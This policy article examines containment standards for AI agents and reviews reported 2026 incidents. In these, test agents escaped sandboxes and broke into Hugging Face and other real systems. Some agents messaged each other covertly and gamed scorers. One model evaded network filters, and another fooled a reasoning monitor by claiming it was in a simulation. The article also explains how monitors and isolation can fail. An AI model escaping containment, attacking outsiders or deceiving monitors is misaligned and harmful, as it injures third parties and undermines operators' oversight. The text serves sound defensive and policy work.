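# Standards for containing advanced AI models: what they would specify and who could set them

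## What are AI containment and technical standards?

AI containment means the barriers, monitoring and shutdown arrangements that keep an AI model's actions, and copies of the model, within limits set by its operator. A technical standard is a written set of requirements or test methods that several parties have agreed to use. The proposal for containment standards is roughly that companies building the most capable models should hold them behind barriers of known and comparable strength, with stronger barriers for more capable models.

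Containment has become a practical matter because many models now work as agents, which use software tools over many steps, often with little supervision. An agent can run code, open files and send requests over a network. Developers usually run it in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment separated from other systems. The containment boundary divides what the agent may reach from what it may not, and a channel is any route across that boundary, intended or not. Sandboxes do not always contain agents. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 disclosures, made by four AI companies between July and October 2026, of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or testing.

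### What containment guards against

The word covers three jobs that call for different evidence.

One aim of containment is to stop an agent from acting outside its task. In October 2026 the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for organisations that train and test agents. They called this kind of failure an "SI control incident". (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term that a recent executive order told federal agencies to use for AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.) According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the term means significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator has imposed to define the task or maintain human oversight. The computer system is the source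 of such an incident, rather than the target as in an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The threshold is fairly low, since an unauthorised payment or a message to an outsider can count. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses "loss of control" for a more serious failure, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI and the consequences may be catastrophic.

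Containment can also protect the model itself from being copied. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large collection of numbers, and anyone with a copy can run it without the operator's filters or monitors. A thief might take the weights, or an agent with the right access might copy them. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies ask operators to watch the channels through which copies could leave and those that would let a model run unmonitored.

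A model can also cause harm through misuse, when it stays inside its sandbox but carries out a user's harmful request. NIST is considering guidance on misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions that would be separate from its guidance on cybersecurity incidents. The reason, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, is that a technically secure system can still cause harm.

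A single barrier, such as a monitored network gateway, can stop an agent straying outside its limits, a thief moving files and a malicious customer. But evidence that a barrier protects against one of these threats does not show that it protects against the others. If a sandbox has contained an agent through a month of trials, that is little evidence that it would stop an employee with a password.

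The agencies' definition treats an action as "instructed" if an attacker caused it, for instance by planting commands in text that the agent reads, so such an action is not in itself a control incident. In TechRadar, Mitiga's co-founder calls this a blind spot. The distinction makes sense for classifying incidents afterwards, because it separates an agent that departed from its instructions from one that followed bad instructions. It matters much less for designing a barrier, because a barrier can block a connection regardless of whether the agent or an attacker prompted it.

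Alignment concerns what a model tries to do, while containment concerns what it can do, whatever it tries. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) described containment as a tool for testing systems while researchers work on sturdier properties, not as a long-term solution. These properties include value learning (the system learns what people value and furthers it) and corrigibility (the system helps its makers fix its faults, or at least does not resist). They wrote that a system with both would not need containment. That is true of the danger they had in mind, a machine that escapes, but even a perfectly aligned model needs protection from theft, because somebody could copy the file and retrain it.

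### Where the idea comes from

Computer scientists studied containment long before advanced AI existed. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run an untrusted program without letting it pass information to anyone else. In his example, the customer gives confidential data to a service program that another party owns, and the program may secretly send the data to its owner. Unlike wrong answers, which the customer can use as evidence for a complaint, a leak generally leaves no sign.

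Lampson, then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, sorted possible leaks by the kind of channel they use. Storage channels are files and similar places where the program writes and an outsider later reads. Legitimate channels have a proper purpose but can also carry extra information. For example, the owner has to see the bill for the service, and its figures can encode a little data. Covert channels are things nobody meant for communication, such as the program's effect on how busy the machine is.

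Total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program, would solve this problem. Lampson rejected the rule as impractical because even routine operating system services can carry a signal, and a useful program can hardly do without them. The alternative is to list every channel and block each one, but he doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. For a customer willing to accept some leakage, he suggested the easier option of limiting how much information a covert channel can carry.

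Babcock and colleagues worried about a program with purposes of its own, whereas the untrusted program of 1973 was a tool of its owner. They had in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or surpasses people at most cognitive tasks. It would be under test in a laboratory, most likely on a cluster of machines in a single data centre with no internet connection. They borrowed the thesis that such a system would come to seek self-preservation and resources almost whatever its goal, and so might falsify its own tests or hide copies of itself. The thesis is contestable, but they noted that even if it is false, it may still serve as an upper bound on how hard the problem could get.

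Their guidelines called for a container with several dissimilar layers, so that a flaw in one layer would not compromise the whole. They distrusted any single product because every major virtualisation and sandboxing tool they looked at had been found to have critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years. They also considered disconnecting the network insufficient, since that does not protect the tests, the monitoring or the hardware from tampering. They wanted tripwires, which are monitors that shut the system down on signs of trouble, and they wanted developers to consider what the system should not be allowed to learn and how it might trick or persuade the people around it. The container also had to be usable, because researchers who find a security measure obstructive will break it to get on with their work.

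That worry about usability led them to describe levels of containment:

| Level | What it demands | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Simple and convenient enough that researchers who expect no breakthrough will still use it | Firewalls, virtual machines, software sandboxes |
| Medium | Modest added cost, within the same order of magnitude | Independent real-time supervision that staff test with drills; specialised hardware |
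| Heavy | Strong theoretical reason to believe that even a superintelligent system could not get round it | Output limited to a few yes-or-no answers |

This looks like an early sketch of a graded standard, but the levels are based largely on how much inconvenience researchers will tolerate. Babcock and colleagues left the question of which system needs which level to future work.

The 2017 picture only partly fits the agents of 2026. Operators want these agents to use tools and sometimes outside networks, so a sealed laboratory would often prevent them from doing their work. Modern sandboxes therefore include what Lampson called legitimate channels, which need monitoring. The October 2026 practices call for a strict list of permitted destinations and a monitored gateway for whatever access the task requires. They also advise operators to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations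 frequently.

### What a standard is

In February 1904 a fire burned through downtown Baltimore for more than thirty hours and destroyed 1,526 buildings. Fire companies came from as far away as New York, but many could do nothing because their hose couplings did not fit the city's hydrants. Breitenberg (2009), in *The ABC's of Standards Activities*, a primer for NIST, contrasts this with a fire in Fall River, Massachusetts, about two decades later. Twenty neighbouring towns could help save that city because their hydrants and couplings matched.

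Such an agreement on couplings is a standard in the formal sense. For the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a standard is a text with rules or guidelines that people can apply again and again, and it needs both consensus and the approval of a recognised body. StandardsPortal and ASQ's *Standards 101* give similar definitions in their glossaries. Anyone can check a hose's fit on the spot, but nobody can tell by looking whether a sandbox will contain a model, so the kind of standard matters a good deal.

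Terminology standards define words. If one company counts an agent's blocked attempt to leave its sandbox as an incident and another does not, their incident figures cannot be compared. The agencies define a "near-miss" separately to try to prevent this. Test-method standards specify how to measure something, including sampling and the order of the tests. Product standards set the requirements a product must meet to be fit for its purpose. The Croatian standards body, HZN, defines these three kinds in *Types of standards*. Management-system standards cover how an organisation runs its processes, assigns responsibility and keeps records. One document can combine several kinds.

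The difference between the last two matters for containment because a company can have excellent procedures for approving a sandbox and still approve a bad one. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) reports that AI standards work had mostly covered terminology and had recently begun to cover management, with more still to do on measurement, product testing and interfaces. Terminology and management are easier to agree on because neither requires deciding how strong a barrier must be.

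Standards also differ in how they state a requirement. A prescriptive requirement (Breitenberg calls it a design requirement) specifies the measure to use, while a performance requirement specifies the result to achieve. In Breitenberg's example, requiring a water pipe to be copper of a given gauge is prescriptive, while requiring it to withstand a given pressure, with a test to show it, is a performance requirement. For containment, a prescriptive requirement might be that all network traffic pass through a monitored gateway. A performance requirement might be that an agent of a stated ability fail to reach any outside system in a stated set of trials. Lampson's cap on covert channels is a performance requirement because it sets a result and leaves the method open.

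The White House budget office, OMB (2016), tells US agencies in its Circular A-119 to prefer performance standards where feasible and appropriate. Such standards leave room for new methods, which ought to suit a technology that changes every few months. But Breitenberg notes that performance standards are harder to write, and that it is harder to show that a product meets them. An inspector can measure the gauge of a copper pipe in a minute, whereas showing that an agent cannot get out requires a tester to rule out every possible escape. Lampson's doubt about finding every channel applies to testers as well as designers. In practice, most standards mix the two kinds, and even a performance standard usually prescribes its test method in detail so that different laboratories get the same answer.

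### From a draft to legal force

A standard usually starts as a proposal to a standards body. The body gives notice of the work, a committee drafts a text, and interested parties comment and object. The process ends in consensus, which OMB defines as general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity, after a fair hearing of objections. International standards typically come up for revision every five years (*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*), which is a long time in AI, although a committee can reopen one sooner.

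Conformity assessment means showing that a product, process or organisation meets the requirements. The supplier may declare that it does, a laboratory may test the product, or an inspector may examine it. In certification, a third party attests to the result. Accreditation checks that the assessors are competent. These routes differ greatly in cost and in how much an outsider should trust them. OMB's circular sets no general preference among them and lets each agency choose the one that fits its needs.

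A standard is voluntary until a regulation refers to it, which gives it legal force, or a public or private buyer writes it into the terms of purchase, which can bind the supplier by contract. According to Breitenberg, the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, first issued in 1914, had become part of the rules of 49 US states and every Canadian province. Markets can have a similar effect without any law. Hospitals and other informed buyers of medical products often insist on voluntary standards, partly for fear of lawsuits, so a manufacturer that ignores those standards will struggle to sell.

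US federal agencies must use consensus standards instead of their own rules unless doing so would be illegal or impractical. If no suitable consensus standard exists, OMB lets an agency use a standard developed outside the consensus process, ask a standards body to develop one, or write its own.

### A company's policy and an agreed standard

AI companies also write their own safety policies, and a detailed one can closely resemble a standard. Breitenberg includes a category of "company standards", which a firm writes for its own products or purchases, but OMB's definition excludes institutional codes of ethics.

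An agreed standard differs from a company's policy in who controls the text. OMB expects the process for setting a standard to be open to interested parties, with no single interest dominating, and to include a way to appeal. A company's policy needs none of these, because the company decides what the policy requires, judges whether it has complied, and can amend a requirement that becomes expensive. The company can also amend its policy in a week when a new model invalidates an old assumption, while a consensus committee is unlikely to act that quickly.

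A committee can easily agree on a requirement that outsiders can't check, such as "appropriate safeguards", because each member can read the phrase differently. To check a requirement, an outsider needs access to the system, a defined boundary, a stated result and a test that others can repeat. A company could offer all of these under its own policy, but it would still decide what counts as passing.

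The October 2026 practices fall somewhere between a company policy and a standard. Government agencies wrote them with feedback from members of a NIST task group on agent capabilities, monitoring and containment, according to ExecutiveGov. Any company can adopt the same text, which recommends independent external auditors. But adoption is voluntary, and The Vanguard USA's summary says companies should start or resume a training run, an evaluation or a deployment only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk. An auditor could confirm that the executives had signed off, but the executives would still decide whether the risk was low enough.

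## What went wrong in 2026, and could a standard have prevented it?

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into outsiders' computer systems while their developers were testing them. The first case to become public was an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI had switched off some safeguards, including the filters that block dangerous cyber requests in its products, to measure the models' full ability. An evaluation without those filters depends heavily on its sandbox. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an unreleased research model, which accounted for most of the attack.

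The sandbox had no direct internet connection, but agents could use an internal service that supplied software packages. From 8 July they used a previously unknown flaw in that service to reach the internet, where they found credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure, obtained some of its internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

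OpenAI brought in two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, and were looking for ways to trick the automated scorer. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and did not examine the earlier warnings or the planned fixes, so the account of who knew what, and when, is OpenAI's own.

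Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the intrusion on 16 July. By then the company had gone to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, when the agents had been reaching the internet for eleven days, an alert about OpenAI's internal systems started an investigation. Staff found evidence on 20 July that OpenAI's agents were involved, and OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

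There had been earlier warnings. In late May agents reached the internet, and an internal team saw some of this activity. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of the package service. They took the service offline, blocked the weaknesses they knew about and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents found another way out the next day.

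OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. It has since begun to restrict outbound connections to an approved list, put high-risk code in stronger sandboxes and add a second, independent layer of network isolation. It has also expanded automated monitoring of models' written reasoning. OpenAI expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the run if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company says its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, which may be right, but it improved the monitoring after learning what this attack looked like.

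### One contractor, several developers

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. It found three break-ins, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three involved test environments run by Irregular, a contractor that assesses models' hacking abilities. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a connection was open. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular and says neither company knew about it.

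In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. A research model broke into another company's application but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

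Anthropic began its search on 23 July, stopped all cyber evaluations that day and identified the three incidents the next day. It sent notifications on 27 July. The two victims it reached had not noticed anything, although the earliest of the three incidents dated from April. In a later assessment, Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in, from January, which its first search had missed. It found this one in August while gathering records for METR, then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

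Anthropic conceded in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments. It also built a monitor that can block an escape attempt before the action runs. Outside testers who use unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now commit to checking the sandbox's isolation before every evaluation, telling the model what is out of bounds and monitoring the run as it happens.

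Models from Meta and OpenAI also reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). The OpenAI case was separate from the Hugging Face attack. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says its investigation found that one evaluation had affected several customers. Its engineers had chosen a company name they thought was fictional and did not notice that it matched a real domain. The contractor has since disabled the evaluation and is expanding its manual review of what models do during tests.

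Irregular says the later disclosures involve the same underlying issue, which it traces to a single scenario. But Anthropic's first three incidents arose in three different scenarios, so an unlucky name can explain only some of what happened, and the common factor is the open connection.

There is less evidence about Google. *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily* (Cross, 2026) reports that a Gemini model also left a test environment and accessed real systems. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* notes that Irregular's website lists Google as a customer, but that does not show that Irregular ran the Gemini test.

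### Late notice and a failed shutdown

In September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that OpenAI agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal run by the government agency Services Australia. They accessed public and non-public files. OpenAI took 84 days to notify the agency, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. Much of that delay may have been slow detection if the 84 days ran from the breach, but if they ran from when OpenAI found it, the company knew for 84 days before notifying the agency.

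OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has admitted that disclosure was slower than he would have liked. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* quotes him as saying the company was trying to balance transparency against the need to understand petabytes of activity logs. Cross reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations and is spending $500,000 a day on the review.

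There were probably far fewer break-ins than episodes under review. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of episodes. But according to Tom's Hardware, that total includes failed attempts and some tests in which staff were trying to provoke bad behaviour, and most episodes have caused no real-world harm.

On 20 September an OpenAI research model got round network filters during training and contacted a public chatbot outside the company. This time OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had added more safeguards.

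OpenAI had detected the problem far faster than in July, but it still could not stop the run promptly.

### What kind of failure was each one?

ComplexDiscovery, a publication on legal technology, distinguishes a sandbox escape from an action outside the permitted scope. The Hugging Face attack involved an escape. In Irregular's tests, the models used a connection that was already open. In a case the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so the problem was what the model did with it. A stronger sandbox would help mainly with cases like the Hugging Face attack.

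The table below sorts the incidents by what failed. Good practice here means ordinary security advice, such as giving each program only the access it needs, and the containment guidelines that Babcock and colleagues published in 2017.

| Incident | What failed | Did good practice already forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | An unknown flaw in a supporting service; staff saw warnings but let testing continue | Partly. Nobody can forbid an unknown flaw, but the 2017 guidelines called for dissimilar layers and automatic shutdown |
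| Anthropic's four break-ins | Wrong network settings; unclear duties between developer and contractor; too little monitoring | Yes. Somebody should have checked that the closed network was closed |
| Meta's case, and OpenAI's separate case at Irregular | Wrong network settings at a shared contractor | Yes, for the same reason |
| Google's case | Not established | Not established |
| Medicare portal | Late notification; the reported facts do not settle how the agents got in | Prompt warning is normal practice, but AI developers had no agreed deadline |
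| OpenAI's September incident | Network filters that the model got round; a shutdown that did not work | Yes for the shutdown, which the 2017 guidelines treated as basic |

A standard would most likely have prevented the Irregular cases. It could have named the party responsible for the network and required a connection test before each run, which takes little effort. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

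It is harder to say whether a standard would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. A rule that staff must stop a run when agents cross the containment boundary would have applied on 27 June at the latest. But OpenAI halted cyber evaluations in early July, fixed the problems it had found, and had problems again within a day of restarting. To prevent the attack, a standard would also have had to keep the tests halted until someone had shown that the whole environment was secure, including the parts that had not yet failed.

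The relevant requirement for the September incident is a working shutdown, tested in regular drills. A notification deadline would not have kept agents out of the Medicare portal, but it would have let Services Australia investigate sooner. No common rule existed. An OpenAI spokesperson told ITPro (*OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*) that the AI community lacked a clear standard for reporting misalignment and that OpenAI was developing its own framework.

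A standard that merely required "monitoring" would achieve little, because a company could truthfully report that it was monitoring its agents even if its monitor would miss a break-in. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on records of the earlier incidents, the ones that block actions in real time caught the behaviour reliably. But monitors that review a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because the model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true.

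### The economic case for common rules

Developers pay for containment, but much of the damage falls on people who had no part in the test. Hugging Face had to investigate an attack launched from another company's laboratory and repair the damage. Irregular said it had no evidence that any customer's data had leaked. Woodward, a professor quoted in The Record, thought this was probably true but potentially misleading, because the victims were third parties.

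A developer that spends another week on checks bears the full cost of the delay, but it bears the cost of harm to outsiders only if a court, a regulator or bad publicity forces it to. Economists call costs that fall on outsiders externalities, and these usually lead to too little spending on prevention.

OpenAI's $500,000 a day shows that developers bear some of the cost, but they pay only after they look for incidents. The victims in Anthropic's case had not noticed the break-ins, so Anthropic might have paid nothing if it had never searched its records. That gives a less scrupulous company a reason not to search.

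The case for a standard is stronger because developers share contractors, so one contractor's mistake can affect several developers at once. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, which can involve thousands of simulations. If it added two days of checks, it might lose work to a faster competitor unless every customer wanted the same checks. Anthropic's new conditions for testers help, but they cover only Anthropic's models, so a contractor with three large customers could end up following three different sets of rules.

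Extra security work can also put a developer at a competitive disadvantage. Before the July disclosures, Anthropic had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features, which its rivals did not have to do. Anthropic now argues that the industry needs a verifiable way to coordinate its pace, partly to prevent a race to the bottom. Developers do have an incentive to put new products ahead of security when their rivals can do so. But Anthropic also has an obvious interest in rivals facing similar burdens, and smaller developers might struggle with rules that a large one can easily meet.

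Another possible remedy is for courts to make developers pay for the damage their agents cause, which would also discourage carelessness. But to decide whether a developer had been negligent, a court would need some idea of reasonable care, and an agreed standard could supply it.

### Were these ordinary security failures?

Some observers think the incidents mostly show the need to apply familiar safeguards properly. ITPro's *The OpenAI and Anthropic containment breaches are a bit spooky*, an opinion column, argues that the agents were following their programming and that businesses should check their settings repeatedly. Irregular also believes that better use of existing safeguards would have prevented most incidents of this kind, but doubts this will remain true as models improve. After the first two companies disclosed incidents, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two cases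 in nine days did not establish an industry pattern.

This view is largely right for the Irregular cases. The models used basic techniques and an open connection that a competent check would have found.

It fits the Hugging Face attack less well. The column suggests that OpenAI's agents may have left notes as part of their task. But Wijk and colleagues found that the message board was unsanctioned and that agents acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. Anthropic has also moved away from its first explanation, given in July, that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. After a fuller analysis, it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks.

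Agents also make ordinary mistakes more dangerous. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. A human tester might never find the gap left by such a mistake, but developers run these evaluations many thousands of times with models that keep trying.

Many standards exist to prevent ordinary mistakes, but one that only repeated Anthropic's existing rule against internet access would have changed nothing. The standard would have to require a check that the rule was being followed, and someone outside the hurried team would need to see the result.

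### Should testing be air-gapped?

An air-gapped system has no network connection to the outside world. The ITPro column raises the possibility that OpenAI should have tested its research model in such a system, given how capable the model was and how few safeguards it had. An air gap would have stopped the agents from reaching Hugging Face and kept Anthropic's models away from their victims.

Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, because real attackers use the internet. A test without it might understate how much a model could help a criminal. This is a fair point about some future tests, but it does not excuse the 2026 failures, because Anthropic's evaluations were meant to run without internet access.

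Air-gapping the whole test is also difficult in practice, because outside testers usually send requests to a model that stays on the developer's servers. The developer would have to either hand over the weights, which would create a new risk of theft, or bring the testers onto its own premises. Anthropic's rules for outside testers therefore allow one connection, to the model itself, and no internet access by default. OpenAI now bars high-risk workloads from direct and indirect internet access, except through a controlled service that supplies stored web content.

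Neither arrangement is a full air gap, so both depend on the remaining connections being secure. OpenAI published its plan on 26 August, less than four weeks before the model contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September. That is a good reason to test a company's isolation directly instead of relying on its description.

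## What would a containment standard have to specify?

A containment standard would first have to specify which activities it covers and what hazard it assumes. It would also have to specify where the containment boundary is, which channels cross it, how much access an agent gets, and how the operator protects the model's weights. Finally, it would need rules on who monitors the agent, who can shut it down, when it may restart, what contractors must do, and what the operator must record and report.

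The most developed official text on these matters is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the voluntary practices of 16 October. The agencies meant them as a guide to handling incidents, and expected the details to keep changing as new technical solutions appeared. The practices touch on nearly everything a standard would need, and what they lack is usually a number or a test.

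### The October 2026 practices

The ten practices cover five stages of an incident, from preparation to reporting. During preparation, operators install technical controls and get staff ready to respond. Detection involves watching for unexpected activity and checking that the monitors are sound. In the response stage, operators preserve evidence and shut the activity down. Recovery means verifying and strengthening containment before any agent resumes work. The last stage is reporting the incident to affected parties, the government and the public.

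Much of this is ordinary security work. Nine of the ten technical controls in the first practice refer to existing cybersecurity guidance. The exception is the advice to give agents clear instructions about the task and its limits, presumably because older guidance dealt with software that could not follow rules written in plain language.

The agencies define a control incident as significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's limits, whether explicit or implicit. Such an incident can occur during development, evaluation or use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

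A near-miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". The agencies want operators to study near-misses because these events may reveal gaps in the controls.

Even with the separate term, companies may count blocked attempts differently. If a network gateway blocks an agent from reaching forty forbidden addresses, one company may record a near-miss, because a fault in the gateway would have let the agent out, while another records nothing. A standard could settle such cases with worked examples.

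The word "implicit" also makes the definition harder to apply, because an auditor cannot easily check a run against rules that nobody wrote down. But a definition limited to explicit rules would miss actions that few operators would think to prohibit. For example, according to Mitiga's co-founder in TechRadar, one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and it went undetected for 72 days.

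The agencies also ask operators to set their own criteria and severity scores for incidents, and they list severity scores as an area for future work. Until a common scale exists, companies may score similar incidents differently.

### Scope and the hazard assumed

The same model can pass through training, evaluation, use by the developer's own staff and public deployment. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the practices "may also apply" to organisations that deploy them. The Vanguard USA reports that CISA was thinking particularly of unreleased agents with reduced safeguards.

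A separate text, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, covers deployment. CISA (2026) announced in May that it had released this guidance with the NSA and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The risks it covers include excessive privileges, poor configuration and unclear accountability, according to *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026). The guidance advises organisations to deploy agents in small steps and keep reassessing them as threats change.

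Internal use could easily fall outside both texts. A developer's engineers might give an unreleased agent access to source code and live systems for months without calling this an evaluation or a deployment. A standard could avoid arguments over these labels by applying to any agent that meets stated conditions. For example, it might cover every unreleased model that can run code, whatever the developer uses it for.

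Mitiga's co-founder also criticizes the practices' scope. About half of the disclosed incidents reached an outside party, and the practices were not written for these victims, none of whom was training or evaluating an agent. That is true, but a containment standard can hardly impose duties on outside parties. It can protect them by putting duties on the operator, chiefly to contain its agents and to warn promptly when containment fails.

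Any barrier is strong or weak only in relation to some hazard. The agencies tell operators to expect agents that frequently find and exploit weaknesses, which is a sensible assumption but a loose one. A sandbox that holds one agent for an hour may not hold 1,200 agents for a week, especially if they can exchange messages. The hazard clause would therefore have to state the agents' ability, their number, how long they run, which tools they have and which safeguards are off. (How to match barriers to ability is a question of containment levels.)

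It should also state whether anyone is helping the agent, since the barrier has to hold against attackers too.

The clause would also have to name the outcome to prevent. A standard meant to prevent only the loss of control that Somani and colleagues study might allow a small information leak, while one meant to prevent every unauthorised connection would not.

Drafters should probably assume that some barriers will fail. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, starts its incident framework from the premise that incidents are inevitable, and concludes that organisations need better detection to limit the damage, as well as prevention. It also treats observability and controllability (meaning containment) as criteria for evaluating a system.

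### Boundary, channels and access

According to National Law Review, the agencies want operators to define an intended security boundary and scope of action for each agent. An agent with a password or access token can act on systems beyond the machine it runs on. At a NIST workshop in May 2026, participants warned that isolating a single host may not stop a compromised agent, because it can have access to several tools and connected services. ExecutiveGov reports that they wanted more work on "authorization-scoped containment", which limits an agent by what it has permission to do.

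Mitiga's co-founder makes a related criticism of the October practices. The agencies name four layers to monitor: the model, the harness (the software that connects the model to its tools), the host machine and the network. They leave out identity, meaning the accounts, tokens and permissions through which a deployed agent acts. The criticism seems fair. The agencies do call for limiting each agent's access to what its task needs, but an operator who watched only the four layers might not notice an agent using a valid token for the wrong purpose.

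A standard would need to require an inventory of connections and an inventory of permissions. Each entry should record what the channel is for, who is responsible for it, what can pass in each direction and when someone last tested it. The agencies ask operators to map and restrict unauthorised communication, both within the organisation and with the outside. They ask the same for persistence mechanisms, which let a program survive a restart or regain access later.

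No inventory of channels is certain to be complete, as Lampson's doubts about covert channels suggest. A clause that required an operator to list "all channels" would force it to certify something nobody can know. A more honest clause would specify how the operator must search for channels, how often, and what happens when a new one turns up.

Supporting services belong in the inventory too, since OpenAI's agents got out through one in July.

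For isolation, the agencies recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, which the operator discards after a run along with anything an agent has hidden there. They also recommend limiting communication between agents to intended channels. A tester could check the first measure by leaving a harmless marker in one run and searching for it in the next, and the second by placing two agents in separate environments and seeing whether a message from one can reach the other.

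A standard would need a separate clause for the model's weights, covering both copying and unmonitored use. Because a large model's weights fill a very large file, the standard could limit copying by capping how much data may leave the environment each day. It could also require the operator to compare the computing time its machines used with the time its monitors recorded. An unexplained difference would suggest that a person or an AI agent was running the model without being monitored.

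After an incident, the agencies want operators to preserve the weights and intermediate checkpoints (versions saved partway through training) as far as the investigation requires. Each preserved copy is one more that could be stolen, so the protection clause has to cover stored evidence too.

### Monitoring and shutdown

The detection practices assume that the monitor itself could be compromised. National Law Review reports that operators should make sure agents cannot access monitoring processes or logs, and should treat a model's outputs as possible attacks on the monitor that reads them. The agencies also recommend canaries, which are decoys placed where no agent should go, so that any contact with one shows that an agent has crossed the boundary.

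A standard could make the separation of agent and monitor a pass-or-fail requirement. A tester with exactly the agent's permissions would try to read, change or stop the monitor, and the system would fail if any attempt succeeded. Detection needs a graded measure, so the operator could stage harmless violations and report how many the monitor caught and how quickly.

Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that the October guidance cautions against relying solely on AI systems to watch and restrain other AI systems. But METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI monitors because of the volume of data. People could not read everything, so it would be more practical to require them to review a random sample and every severe alert, and to require at least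 one monitor that follows fixed rules. A rule that blocks every unlisted address, for example, works the same way however persuasive the agent's reasoning is.

A standard would have to specify what triggers a shutdown, the time limit for completing it and who has the authority to order it. According to The Vanguard USA, the agencies want shutdown policies that cover unintended activity, control failures, and monitor outages or tampering. Outages matter because an operator whose monitor has stopped working does not know whether the agent is behaving as intended. A standard could require the run to stop automatically if the monitor fails.

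Participants at the NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, MeriTalk reports. That favours automatic shutdown, which the agencies recommend for the affected runs, along with a pause for similar agents. Johnson reports that they also want executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project.

Requiring executive approval makes more sense for restarting a run than for stopping one. A rule that makes a responder find a vice-president at three in the morning before stopping a run will do harm by delaying the stop. A standard could let any responder on duty stop a run without penalty, even if the alarm turns out to be false, and require a senior person to approve the restart.

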